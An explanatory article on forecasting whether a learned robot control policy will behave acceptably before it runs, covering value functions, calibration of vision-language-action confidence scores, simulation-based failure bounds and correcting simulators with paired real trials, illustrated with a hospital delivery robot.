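# Deciding Whether to Run a Learned Control Policy: Guarantees on Its Future Behaviour

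## The decision to run a learned policy

A learned control policy is a rule, usually a neural network trained on data or by trial and error, that chooses a machine's actions. Such policies increasingly control robots that handle objects, deliver goods or perform acrobatics. Before each run, someone has to decide whether to let the policy run from the current situation, and that person would like to predict how it will go.

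*Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories* (Dietterich and Hostetler, 2022) gives the example of a person who wants to send their personal robot across campus to fetch breakfast from the cafeteria. The robot learned its policy by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by rewards. Whether it gets into trouble depends on the weather, its battery charge, the time of day and the obstacles in its way. The owner can still choose to walk to the cafeteria instead until they press GO, after which the policy controls the robot.

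The decision to start a learned policy has to come from outside the policy, because the policy itself is unreliable for deciding this. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. When given instructions that were impossible in the scene, two versions of one policy, GR00T, never held still in 400 episodes. In 61% of episodes with one version and 73% with the other, the robot carried out a different task that was possible in the scene.

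### The terms of the problem

Most work on this question models the machine and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ of each next state. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the machine got there. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, use the example of a doughnut truck that must cross a road network without meeting a motorcycle gang that would steal its load. A state consists of the positions of the truck and the gang. The actions are to go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay. The reward is 1,000 for reaching the destination uncaught and −1,000 for running into the gang. Since the gang moves partly at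 random, the same action in the same state can end well or badly.

A *policy*, written $\pi$, maps each state to an action, for example "turn left if there is a gang two junctions ahead". Some policies instead draw the action at random with probabilities that depend on the state, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a policy this way. Either way, the policy here stays fixed while it runs. If the robot kept learning during the trip, its policy would be different by the end, and records of earlier runs would be less reliable for predicting its behaviour.

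The *start state* $s_0$ is the state of the machine and its surroundings when the user must decide whether to run the policy. For example, the battery is at 40%, it is raining, the time is ten past eight and there are bicycles across the path. The *start-state distribution* $P_0$ gives the probability of each start state. If it rains on one morning in five, $P_0$ puts a total probability of 0.2 on rainy start states. In a simulated problem, the designer chooses $P_0$. One of Dietterich and Hostetler's test problems concerns tamarisk, an invasive tree, in a river network with seven edges, and each edge starts out empty, invaded or occupied by a native tree with equal probability. For a robot in a real building, nobody can write $P_0$ down, so recorded runs have to be used instead. The start state can matter a good deal. In 60 navigation trials of a hospital-ward robot, *Development of smart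 patient care robot with enhanced autonomous navigation* found that narrow doorways caused the most trouble, so a job that begins in front of one has different odds of success from a job along an open corridor.

Running $\pi$ from $s_0$ for $H$ steps produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states, actions and rewards

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_0, \; s_1, a_1, r_1, \; \dots, \; s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, r_{H-1}, \; s_H).$$

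The *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps in a run, which is 50 in the tamarisk problem. The *behaviour measure* $b_t$ is the value at step $t$ of the quantity the user cares about, and the whole run yields a list $b = (b_1, \dots, b_H)$. For example, if the steps of a three-step run cost 1, 4 and 2 units, then $b = (1, 4, 2)$ when the measure is the cost of the current step, and $b = (1, 5, 7)$ when it is the total cost so far.

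*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) attributes differences in outcome between runs to the initial condition, chance in how the world responds, and chance in the policy's own actions. When the user makes the GO decision, the initial condition is settled, at least as far as the user can observe it. The other two are not, so even a perfect model of the robot could only give probabilities.

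### Before the run and after it

A prospective statement is about a future run and can draw only on what the user knows at $s_0$. A retrospective explanation starts from a finished trajectory and explains, for example, why the robot turned left at the library. Dietterich and Hostetler observe that most research on trustworthy AI produces retrospective explanations, which arrive too late for someone deciding whether to press GO. Israelsen and colleagues also object that methods for explaining a machine's decisions are usually based on the assumption that the machine can do the task, and so leave open whether anyone should assign it.

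Understanding a policy's past behaviour can improve a forecast. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants looked at part of an agent's trajectory, guessed its next action, read an explanation and guessed again. They guessed significantly better with the paper's explanations than with none, and about as well as with explanations by human experts. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes judging explanations by this test and extending it to the next several actions. But the breakfast robot's owner cares less about the robot's next turn than about how likely the whole trip is to go wrong. That depends on the surroundings as much as on the robot's actions, and a reader's improved guess does not come with an error rate.

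*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports an online study with 155 people of whether a statement before the run helps. Each participant had to bring a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, and could steer by hand, let the robot drive or abort. For some tasks, the screen showed a one-line report of the robot's confidence in reaching the goal, computed from 100 simulated runs on the same map. Participants failed significantly less often with these reports than without them, and they aborted more often. Their stated trust in the robot hardly changed, so the benefit probably came from knowing which tasks to be careful with. A grid on a web page is very different from a hospital, and the report gave only a verbal label ("good", "fair", "bad") with no error rate. Still, the study is evidence that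 people act on such information when they get it in time.

### The average run and the next run

Many forecasts that seem to be about a policy's future behaviour describe its average over many runs, but the user needs to know about the one run they are about to start.

Statisticians separate the two with two kinds of interval, which *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2017) sets out for medical treatment policies. A confidence interval locates a fixed but unknown quantity such as the mean. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain one new observation. Suppose that $n$ past runs had mean $\bar{y}$ and standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}$, and that outcomes follow a normal distribution. Then the intervals are

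$$\text{mean: } \; \bar{y} \pm t\,\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{next run: } \; \bar{y} \pm t\,\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

where $t$ is a constant close to 2 for 95% intervals and large $n$. Say the breakfast robot has made 400 trips that took 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 19.5 to 20.5 minutes. The 95% prediction interval for tomorrow's trip runs from about 10 to 30. More data would shrink the first interval towards a point, but would barely change the second, because trips really do differ by that much. An owner with a lecture in 25 minutes needs the second.

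A confidence interval for the average effect and a prediction interval for one person can differ in more than width. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) simulates a trial with 50,000 participants in which a treatment cures 3% of people, harms 1% and does nothing for the other 96%. The average effect is clearly positive, at 0.0198, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0174 to 0.0223. Yet the 95% prediction interval for a single person contains only zero, because the treatment has no effect on 96% of people.

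Trained people also confuse the precision of an average with the spread of individual outcomes. Zhang, Heck and colleagues, in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, ran three randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants who saw only the precision of the average could overestimate a treatment's effect considerably. Also showing the spread of individual outcomes made perceptions more accurate.

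In an MDP, the average is called the *value function*, the expected sum of future rewards from a given state. According to Dietterich and Hostetler, most earlier work put confidence intervals around this expectation. Their own intervals are meant to contain the actual rewards from the next run.

### Stating the question

Before any method can be used to predict whether a learned policy will behave acceptably, the user has to decide what to track, for how long, when the limit applies and how often the answer may be wrong.

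The behaviour measure is the quantity to track, and it can be anything that a log can record at each step. Dietterich and Hostetler's slides, *Reinforcement Learning Prediction Intervals with Guaranteed Fidelity*, suggest some part of the state, the immediate reward, the reward so far or the reward still to come. The choice depends on what the user could do with the answer. For the tamarisk problem, they track the total cost so far, which gives a land manager an idea of the expense and time needed to clear the river. If the predicted range looks too expensive, the manager can consider borrowing money to spend more in the early steps, or giving up on this river and funding other conservation work. A forecast of only "cleared" or "not cleared" would not support that choice. People also have to set the limits. For the doughnut truck, Israelsen and colleagues mention delivery time, the fraction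 of damaged doughnuts and the number of police tickets, and a dispatcher and a city official would presumably choose different measures.

The horizon should cover the period for which the user hands over control. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026), on humanoid acrobatics, concerns the probability that a given policy avoids failure over the next $H$ control steps from the current state, which means little unless $H$ is stated. If a robot has an independent 0.2% chance of failing at each step, its chance of failing within 50 steps is $1 - 0.998^{50}$, or 9.5%, and its chance of failing within 100 steps is 18%.

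The user also has to decide when the limit applies. The breakfast robot's owner might require that the reward never drop below zero at any step, which would signal trouble, and that breakfast has been delivered by the last step. A condition on every step is much harder to guarantee than it looks. Fifty ranges, each correct 90% of the time, would all be correct in only about 0.5% of runs if their errors were independent. In practice, errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur together, so the true figure is higher, but a user who wants every range to be correct in 90% of runs has to ask for that specifically.

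Last comes the error rate $\delta$, the largest probability with which the guarantee may fail. Formally, the user asks for lower and upper limits such that

$$\Pr\left(lo_t \le b_t \le hi_t \;\text{ for all } t = 1, \dots, H\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

A smaller $\delta$ gives more confidence but a wider range, and a range that includes both very good and very bad outcomes doesn't help with the decision. The sensible value of $\delta$ depends on how the harm from a failure compares with the benefit of a success.

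Three kinds of evidence can inform the decision to run a learned policy. A *point prediction* is a single number with no guaranteed error rate, such as the probability of success from a given initial state. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this probability to choose between plans. *Simulated runs* test the policy in a model of the world and count the outcomes. The model can itself be learned, as in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), where predicted success rates for six robot policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. A *guarantee* gives limits on the policy's behaviour that hold either with a stated error rate or in every case that a model allows. Conformal prediction can supply the first type of guarantee from the ranks of past errors.

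### A delivery robot in a hospital

Hospital staff already use robots for deliveries every day. According to CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries*, a robot called Moxi carries linens, medication and lab samples at 25 hospitals in the United States. Its maker, Diligent Robotics (2026), says it has to handle conditions including crowded hallways, lift doors and shifting foot traffic. Without a robot, staff make these deliveries on foot. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* describes a medical assistant in Indiana who carried specimens to the lab 10 to 15 times a day, which took at least 90 minutes.

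In an example with invented numbers, a nurse wants a robot of this kind to take an item to another ward, and the policy will run for $H = 50$ steps. Each step has a cost of zero or more, which reflects waiting for a lift, a detour or a brush with a trolley. The behaviour measure is the total cost so far, $C_t$, and the run fails if $C_t$ passes 40 at any step. Because no step has a negative cost, $C_t$ never decreases, so the run fails exactly when $C_{50} > 40$.

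The stakes are on a separate scale, which measures the value to the hospital compared with carrying the item by hand. A successful run saves 10 units. A failed run loses 90, since someone must find the robot, recover the item and perhaps repeat a blood test. If $p$ is the probability of failure, the expected gain from pressing GO is

$$10\,(1 - p) - 90\,p = 10 - 100\,p,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is below 10%.

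| Probability of failure | Expected gain over carrying by hand |
|---|---|
| 2% | +8 |
| 5% | +5 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 15% | −5 |
| 30% | −20 |

In general, with a saving $g$ and a loss $l$, the break-even failure probability is $g/(g + l)$. If a failed run lost 190 units instead of 90, the nurse could accept a failure probability of at most 5%. A robot that fails one time in ten would then lose more than it saves on average, even though the robot itself had not changed.

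The $p$ in this calculation is for the run the nurse is about to start. *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (Relay Robotics, 2026) reports a 99.8% success rate for a pilot with 50 deliveries a day, or about one failure every ten days. That failure rate is far below the break-even value here, but it averages over quiet and crowded corridors. A nurse who can see a bed blocking the corridor and a queue at the lift needs $\Pr(C_{50} > 40 \mid s_0)$ for that $s_0$, and the robot is worth starting only if this probability is below 0.10.

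## Predicting the outcome with a single number

The simplest forecast the nurse could get before pressing GO is one number computed from the start state, usually the run's expected total reward or cost, or its probability of success.

### The expected return

The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$ and runs for $H$ steps, the value function is

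$$V_H^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

With costs in place of rewards, $V_{50}^{\pi}(s_0)$ is the expected value of $C_{50}$, the delivery robot's total cost. Engineers seldom have many runs from exactly the same start state, so they usually fit a neural network to runs from many different ones. Monte Carlo training moves the network's output for each state towards the total that the run went on to collect. Temporal-difference training instead relies on the recursion

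$$V_H^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_0 + V_{H-1}^{\pi}(s_1) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

and moves the output towards the next reward plus the network's own estimate for the next state. Many reinforcement learning methods train such a network alongside the policy anyway, so the forecast can come almost free.

But an average doesn't show whether a run will stay within a limit. Suppose from tonight's start state, policy A always costs about 25, while policy B costs 20 in nine runs of ten and 70 in the tenth. Both have an expected cost of 25, since $0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 70 = 25$, but only B ever exceeds the limit of 40. With the nurse's stakes, A gains 10 units per run and B breaks even on average. If a failed run lost 190 units instead of 90, A would still gain 10 per run, but B would lose an average of 10.

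An expected cost of 25 does put some limit on the risk. Because costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(C_{50} > 40) \le \frac{25}{40} = 62.5\%.$$

This does not help a nurse who needs the probability to be below 10%. The same inequality would guarantee 10% only if the expected cost were 4 or less.

The average is enough when harm is proportional to cost. If each unit of cost were a minute of waiting and there were no limit to stay under, A and B would be equally good over many deliveries, and the value function would be the right number to use.

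### A confidence interval on the average

A confidence interval around the average does not solve this problem. As Dietterich and Hostetler recount, Even-Dar and colleagues computed such intervals for value functions in 2003 with the Hoeffding bound. For the average of $n$ independent runs whose costs lie between 0 and $R$, the bound gives an interval of

$$\bar{C} \pm R\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

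With $R = 100$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 runs from the same start state, the margin is 1.4, so the interval for policy B would extend from about 23.6 to 26.4. The only costs B can produce, 20 and 70, both lie outside that interval. As with the breakfast robot's trips, more runs would only narrow the interval around the average.

### Estimating the whole range of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probability distribution of the return instead of only its mean. It uses a similar recursion, in which the return from a state has the same distribution as the next reward plus the return from the next state. Many versions store the distribution as a set of quantiles. The 0.95 quantile of cost is the cost that 95% of runs do not exceed. Accurate quantiles would distinguish the two policies, because A's 0.95 quantile is about 25 and B's is 70. Dietterich and Hostetler point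 out that the $\delta/2$ and $1 - \delta/2$ quantiles would also give a prediction interval with coverage $1 - \delta$.

However, the learned quantiles are approximate, and their error has no guaranteed bound when the number of runs is finite. Suppose that 20 of the recorded runs of policy B began in situations like tonight's. There is a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) that none of them cost 70, and then those runs would not move the estimated 0.95 quantile away from 20. The network can also add error because it has to generalise from other start states and learns partly from its own earlier estimates.

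For this reason, Dietterich and Hostetler conclude that these methods cannot guarantee that the next run will fall inside the interval. The same is true of risk measures computed from the estimated distribution, such as conditional value at risk (the average over the worst outcomes). Quantile regression, which predicts quantiles directly from the start state, also lacks a guarantee until it is corrected with calibration runs.

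### A probability of success

A nurse who cares only about the limit of 40 can skip the cost forecast and ask for the probability of staying within it. Let $Y = 1$ if the run succeeds and $0$ if it fails. If the only reward is 1 at the end of a successful run, the value function is the probability that $Y = 1$.

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, use this link to train success forecasts. They start from the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, for which lower is better. If the true probability is $p$, a forecast $f$ has an expected score of

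$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f - Y)^2\right] = (f - p)^2 + p(1 - p),$$

which is lowest at $f = p$. The best forecast at any point in a run is therefore the value function there, and temporal-difference training can be used to learn it.

A forecast is *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match how often runs succeed. Writing $C$ for the stated confidence, this means $\Pr(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c$ for every $c$, so that 80% of the runs with a stated confidence of 80% succeed. The usual measure of departures from this is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts $N$ runs into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence $\bar{c}_m$ and success rate $\bar{y}_m$ in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size $n_m$:

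$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_m - \bar{c}_m\right|.$$

For example, take 200 deliveries:

| Stated confidence | Runs | Successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 10 points |
| 75% | 100 | 70 | 5 points |

The ECE is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.075$. Even with an ECE this low, a nurse who starts the robot only when confidence is above 90% can expect a loss. Those runs all come from the top row and fail 15% of the time, so each loses 5 units on average, when the stated confidence implied a gain of 5. The ECE is also noisy when groups are small. In a group of 42 runs with a true success rate of 90%, the observed rate differs from the true rate by nearly 4 points on average through chance alone.

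A low ECE doesn't show that a forecast is useful, either. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues note that a forecaster who always predicts the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of all deliveries go through quiet corridors, where 98% succeed, and half go through crowded ones, where 82% succeed. A constant forecast of 90% has an ECE of zero, but it puts every delivery at the nurse's break-even point. Forecasts of 98% and 82% also have an ECE of zero, and with them the nurse can run the robot only in quiet corridors and gain an average of 8 units per run.

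The separate forecasts do have a better (lower) Brier score than the constant one, 0.084 compared with 0.090. Another measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run had lower confidence than a randomly chosen successful one. A constant forecast can do no better than 0.5, which is chance level.

### Confidence before the first action

Much of the recent work on forecasting success concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that take images and a written instruction as input. Many VLAs choose each movement from a list of discrete options called action tokens and assign a probability to each option. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether these probabilities can forecast success. They averaged the probabilities of the tokens chosen for the first action, so their score was available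 before the robot moved.

The study covered four VLAs, plus compressed versions of one of them, on the simulated household tasks of the LIBERO benchmark. This gave 22 combinations of model and task suite, with 500 trials each. The ECE ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. The worst case was OpenVLA on a suite of long tasks, where it succeeded in 53% of trials. A high success rate did not ensure good calibration. UniVLA succeeded in 97% of trials on one suite and still had an ECE of 0.162. Nearly all of that error must have been underconfidence, because overconfidence can add at most about 0.03 to the ECE at that success rate. A user who trusted the score could have turned down many runs that would have succeeded.

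In all 22 combinations, using the suite's overall success rate as the prediction for every trial would have given a better Brier score than using the model's own confidence. A user needs earlier runs to know that rate, but one who has them is better off using it than raw action probabilities.

The results are poor partly because training fits these probabilities to the next movement, not to the outcome of the task. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of a robot arm moving with an empty gripper. Opening or closing the gripper then doesn't affect the task, but a policy trained on people who opened and closed it at random will be very uncertain about which to do. In their tests, simple summaries of the action probabilities predicted failures with AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.63.

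Zollo and Zemel also tried two ways to improve the confidence estimates. In the first, a language model rephrased the instruction in 20 ways, and they averaged the resulting confidences. For OpenVLA on one suite, this cut the ECE from 0.088 to 0.053. But the new Brier scores were better than those from always predicting the overall success rate in only three of the twelve combinations tested, and by 0.001 or less. The second was Platt scaling, which uses runs with known outcomes to fit an S-shaped curve from raw confidence to success probability. Fitting a separate curve for each dimension of the robot's movement reduced the ECE by almost 20% in some cases compared with a single curve.

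*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) bases its forecast on how familiar a situation is from successful demonstrations. The method assigns every demonstration step a random list of +1s and −1s, then trains a small network to predict the list from the policy's internal representation of that step. The network can learn the list exactly if a situation occurs only once, but if it occurs many times, the different lists average out towards zero, so a small output indicates a familiar situation. Platt scaling then turns the output into a success probability. The method also works for VLAs that have no action tokens.

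These are the results for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, averaged over three LIBERO suites:

| Forecast | ECE before the run | Brier before the run | ECE halfway | Brier halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | 0.212 | 0.222 | 0.092 | 0.176 |
| Rephrased instructions | 0.036 | 0.170 | 0.028 | 0.165 |
| VLAConf | 0.034 | 0.161 | 0.119 | 0.107 |

VLAConf's Brier score improved greatly by the time the robot was halfway through its task, although its ECE got worse. On a second policy, π0.5, its AUROC at the halfway point was 0.876. A constant forecast had a lower ECE at that point (0.017 against 0.062), but its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance.

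The evidence for VLAConf's forecasts made before a run starts is weaker. On π0.5, which succeeded about 91% of the time, the Brier score before the first action was 0.082. A constant forecast at the right rate would score about 0.079 on such runs, although Huang and colleagues tested a constant forecast on a separate set of runs and it scored 0.094. They also tried the method in 151 runs on a real robot arm. For towel folding, which succeeded in 24 of 48 runs, the Brier score was 0.271, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score.

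### Confidence that needs part of the run

Most other recent scores are computed after part of the run has been observed. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) predicts failure from OpenVLA's internal activations, averaged over 40 steps. The AUROC was 0.68 in the first 80 steps and 0.75 in steps 240 to 319. The paper also estimates when each failing run became unrecoverable. A sensitive alarm went off before that point in 88% of failures, but it also went off in 64% of successful runs. A stricter alarm reduced false alarms to 14% but caught only 33% of failures in time.

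*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) retrains the policy so that its action probabilities are higher in successful runs than in failed ones. The AUROC, averaged over forecasts at steps 130 and 260, rose from 0.45 to 0.73. However, task success fell from 58% to 55%, and records of the original policy's behaviour no longer exactly describe the retrained one.

*VLA-Scope* (2026) treats detecting unfamiliar situations and predicting failure as separate tasks. Its classifiers use the initial input to detect situations unlike the training data, but its failure-risk score starts only at step 10. Of 1,400 runs from unfamiliar situations, 751 succeeded, so an unfamiliar start is a poor predictor of failure.

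| Score | Earliest forecast tested |
|---|---|
| Action probabilities (Zollo and Zemel) | Before the first action |
| Resemblance to demonstrations (Huang and colleagues) | Before the first action |
| Failure-risk score (*VLA-Scope*) | Step 10 |
| Internal activations (Rogers and colleagues) | After a 40-step window |
| Retrained action probabilities (Godwin) | Step 130 |

Better forecasts from the first image may be possible. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained simple linear models to estimate the prospects of success from a policy's internal representation of a single moment, in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*. Given two moments from the same task and the same step, the models picked the one with better prospects about 92% of the time. But these pairs came from throughout the runs, so the figure may not hold for the first image.

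### When a single number is enough

Point predictions are quick to compute. VLAConf takes 65 milliseconds per forecast on OpenVLA-OFT, and the method with rephrased instructions takes 713 milliseconds. Point predictions can also be specific to the start state, unlike a success rate averaged over all deliveries.

If the probability is calibrated and the stakes are known, the nurse can decide whether to start the robot from that number alone. The break-even failure probability is 10%, so starting the robot whenever the stated confidence is above 90% is better on average than not starting it, even if some runs with the same stated confidence are riskier than others. This makes a calibrated probability of meeting the target $C_{50} \le 40$ more useful than a wide range of possible costs. But the probability applies only to that target, so a nurse who could tolerate a cost of 60 would need a new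 forecast.

The calibration also has to hold where the robot is used. *Audit Before You Commit* (Abouagour and Min, 2026) studied a simulated robot that taps a surface a few times before making one irreversible attempt to insert a peg. With more taps, its estimate of the hole's position became more precise, but its predicted failure probability became too low by 0.31. With an error that large, a predicted failure risk of 5% would really be 36%. Conformal calibration restored the coverage of the position estimate but still let through confident attempts that were bound to fail. The cause was a 2.1 mm error in the robot's model of the taps, and correcting it cut the failure rate from 35% to 11%.

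## Trying the policy in a simulator first

The user can also forecast a run with a simulator. They load the present situation into it, run the policy many times and count how often the policy fails.

### Counting failures from the present state

For the delivery robot, the software first copies the start state $s_0$ into the simulator, including the robot's position and battery charge, the bed across the corridor and the queue at the lift. It runs the policy for 50 steps and records whether the total cost passed 40. It then restores $s_0$ and repeats the run, with new random draws for everything $s_0$ does not determine, such as when the lift arrives and which way people walk. Conlon and colleagues based their confidence reports on runs like these.

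If $k$ of $n$ runs fail, the observed rate $k/n$ may be too low by luck. The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, allows for this. It is the failure probability $p_U$ at which a result this good or better, meaning $k$ failures or fewer, would have a chance of only $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, a user who repeated the whole procedure many times would get a bound at or above the simulator's true failure probability at least 95% of the time. This guarantee requires that the runs are independent and that the user fixes the number of runs in advance. A user who keeps adding runs until the bound looks good enough loses the guarantee.

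When no run fails, the equation becomes $(1-p_U)^n = \alpha$, which gives these numbers at 95% confidence:

| Failure probability to rule out | Runs needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

The nurse's break-even point is 10%, so 29 runs without a failure would be enough. But a robot with a true failure probability of 5% has only a 23% chance of completing 29 runs without a failure, so this short test would usually reject a robot worth starting.

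A longer test can include some failures and still justify pressing GO. Suppose 8 of 200 simulated runs fail, an observed rate of 4%. The equation then gives $p_U = 7.1\%$. If the simulator is right, the expected gain from pressing GO is at least $10 - 100 \times 0.071 = 2.9$ units. The nurse could accept up to 12 failures in 200 runs, since a 13th would push the bound above 10%.

This method's main strength is that its result applies to tonight's start state. Every simulated run begins in $s_0$, so the long-run failure rate of these runs is also the probability that the next run from $s_0$ will fail. The same runs can also be used to answer other questions. A nurse who could tolerate a cost of 60 would only have to recount the failures with that limit. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) derives similar bounds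 for the expected cost, for quantiles of the cost and for the average over the worst outcomes, without assuming anything about the shape of the cost distribution.

Choosing between several options takes more runs. If the nurse simulates five routes and picks the one with the fewest failures, that route may have done best by chance. Vincent and colleagues show with a simulated robot hand that a bound that ignores this selection can fail. A simple correction is to divide $\alpha$ by the number of options. With five routes, each would then need 44 runs without a failure, instead of 29, to rule out a failure probability of 10%.

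### What the simulator gets wrong

The main weakness is that $p_U$ bounds the failure probability in the simulator, while the nurse wants to know the failure probability in the hospital. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes two common kinds of mismatch. Simulated images differ from real ones in lighting and texture, which can affect policies that act on camera images. Simulators also get physical details wrong, such as friction and the forces between objects in contact. A third problem for the delivery robot is that $s_0$ never includes everything. For example, the simulator has no record of a visitor who is about to come round the corner.

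The rule that decides whether a simulated run succeeded can also be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) gives the example of a checker that reports success when the robot lifts a bottle 3 cm off the table, even if the robot never shakes it.

These errors can be large. *CoRMA* (2026) tested an existing method, FORGE, on two assembly tasks, meshing gears and inserting pegs. FORGE's success rate was close to 100% on both in simulation, but on the real robot it was 25.0% for gears and 12.5% for pegs.

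More simulated runs do not reduce the mismatch. Suppose that from tonight's start state the robot would fail in 12% of real runs but fails in only 4% of simulated ones:

| Simulated runs | Failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 7.1% |
| 2,000 | 80 | 4.8% |
| 20,000 | 800 | 4.2% |

The bound approaches 4%, which is correct for the simulator but wrong for the hospital. Even analysing every path through the same model would give 4%.

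One remedy is to add a safety margin. Vincent and colleagues construct bounds that still hold if the real world differs from the simulator by up to a specified amount. If the nurse assumes that the real failure probability is at most 2 percentage points above the simulated one, the bound from 200 runs rises from 7.1% to 9.1%, and the robot is still worth starting, but with a margin of 3 points it isn't. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, point out that such a bound is valid only if the margin is large enough, and that a larger margin makes the bound looser. Simulated runs alone can't show how large the margin should be.

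*RESET* (2026) measured the mismatch with a procedure much like the nurse's. For each real trial, the researchers recovered the layout of the objects from the first camera frame, rebuilt it in the simulator and ran the same control program there. On one robot, the simulated and real outcomes agreed in 95% of 80 trials. This is only slightly better than predicting success every time, because the robot succeeded in 91% of trials. The result on a second robot is more impressive, because that robot succeeded in only 76% of trials and the simulator matched the outcome in 90%. A third robot, a humanoid, succeeded in 84% of its simulated trials but only 33% of its real ones, although that comparison did not match the layouts trial by trial.

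Most studies compare success rates instead of single runs, and report the correlation between real and simulated rates. *F4R* (2026) trained 24 policies, ran each 20 times on a real robot and 100 times in simulation, and found a correlation of 0.76. But the simulation underestimated one policy for hanging up a cup, which succeeded in 80% of real runs and 20% of simulated ones. In *RoboSnap* (2026), which builds simulated scenes from real ones, the correlation was 0.887, but the simulation overestimated the success rate for one task, which was 50.0% in reality and 73.3% in simulation.

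A high correlation between simulated and real failure rates is useful for ranking policies, but it doesn't make the simulated rates safe to compare with a threshold. Suppose three robots fail in 4%, 12% and 20% of real runs, and the simulator gives exactly half of each figure. The correlation is 1, but the nurse would see a failure rate of 6% for the second robot and start it, at an average loss of 2 units per run.

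### Correcting the simulator with real trials

A few real trials can show how far off the simulator is. *Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that combines many easily obtained predictions with a small number of reliable measurements. In robotics, the predictions are simulated outcomes and the measurements are real ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites a 2023 article in *Science* by Angelopoulos and colleagues as the source of the method.

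The method needs *paired trials*, in which the policy runs from the same starting conditions in reality and in simulation. Let $Y_i$ be the real outcome of pair $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let $\tilde f_1, \dots, \tilde f_N$ be the outcomes of $N$ further simulated runs. The corrected success rate is

$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j}_{\text{simulated success rate}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)}_{\text{correction from paired trials}}.$$

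Say the delivery robot succeeds in 90% of a large number of simulated deliveries. In the paired trials, it succeeds in 88% of the simulated runs but only 74% of the real ones. The corrected rate is

$$0.90 + (0.74 - 0.88) = 0.76.$$

Based on the simulator alone, the failure rate would be exactly at the nurse's break-even point. After the correction, the robot's average failure rate is 24%, and each delivery loses 14 units on average.

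The real trials alone would have given 74%, so the simulator's main benefit is a more precise estimate. If $N$ is large, the variance of the corrected rate is about $\text{Var}(Y - f)/n$, compared with $\text{Var}(Y)/n$ for the real trials alone. Simulation therefore improves precision only if the difference between paired outcomes varies less than the real outcomes do.

Suppose that out of 50 pairs, both runs succeeded in 36, both failed in 5, only the simulated run succeeded in 8, and only the real run succeeded in 1. Then $\text{Var}(Y - f) = 0.160$ and $\text{Var}(Y) = 0.192$, so the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 60 real trials. If the two outcomes had been unrelated, with the same success rates, $\text{Var}(Y - f)$ would have been 0.298, and the nurse would do better to ignore the simulator.

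Badithela and colleagues built this method into a system called SureSim and tested it with two policies for a robot arm that picks up and puts down objects. The first policy had learned from 200 demonstrations with a tomato and had to handle other objects. The second was π0, a general-purpose robot policy, which they had trained further on seven objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They used models from a public collection for the extra simulated runs.

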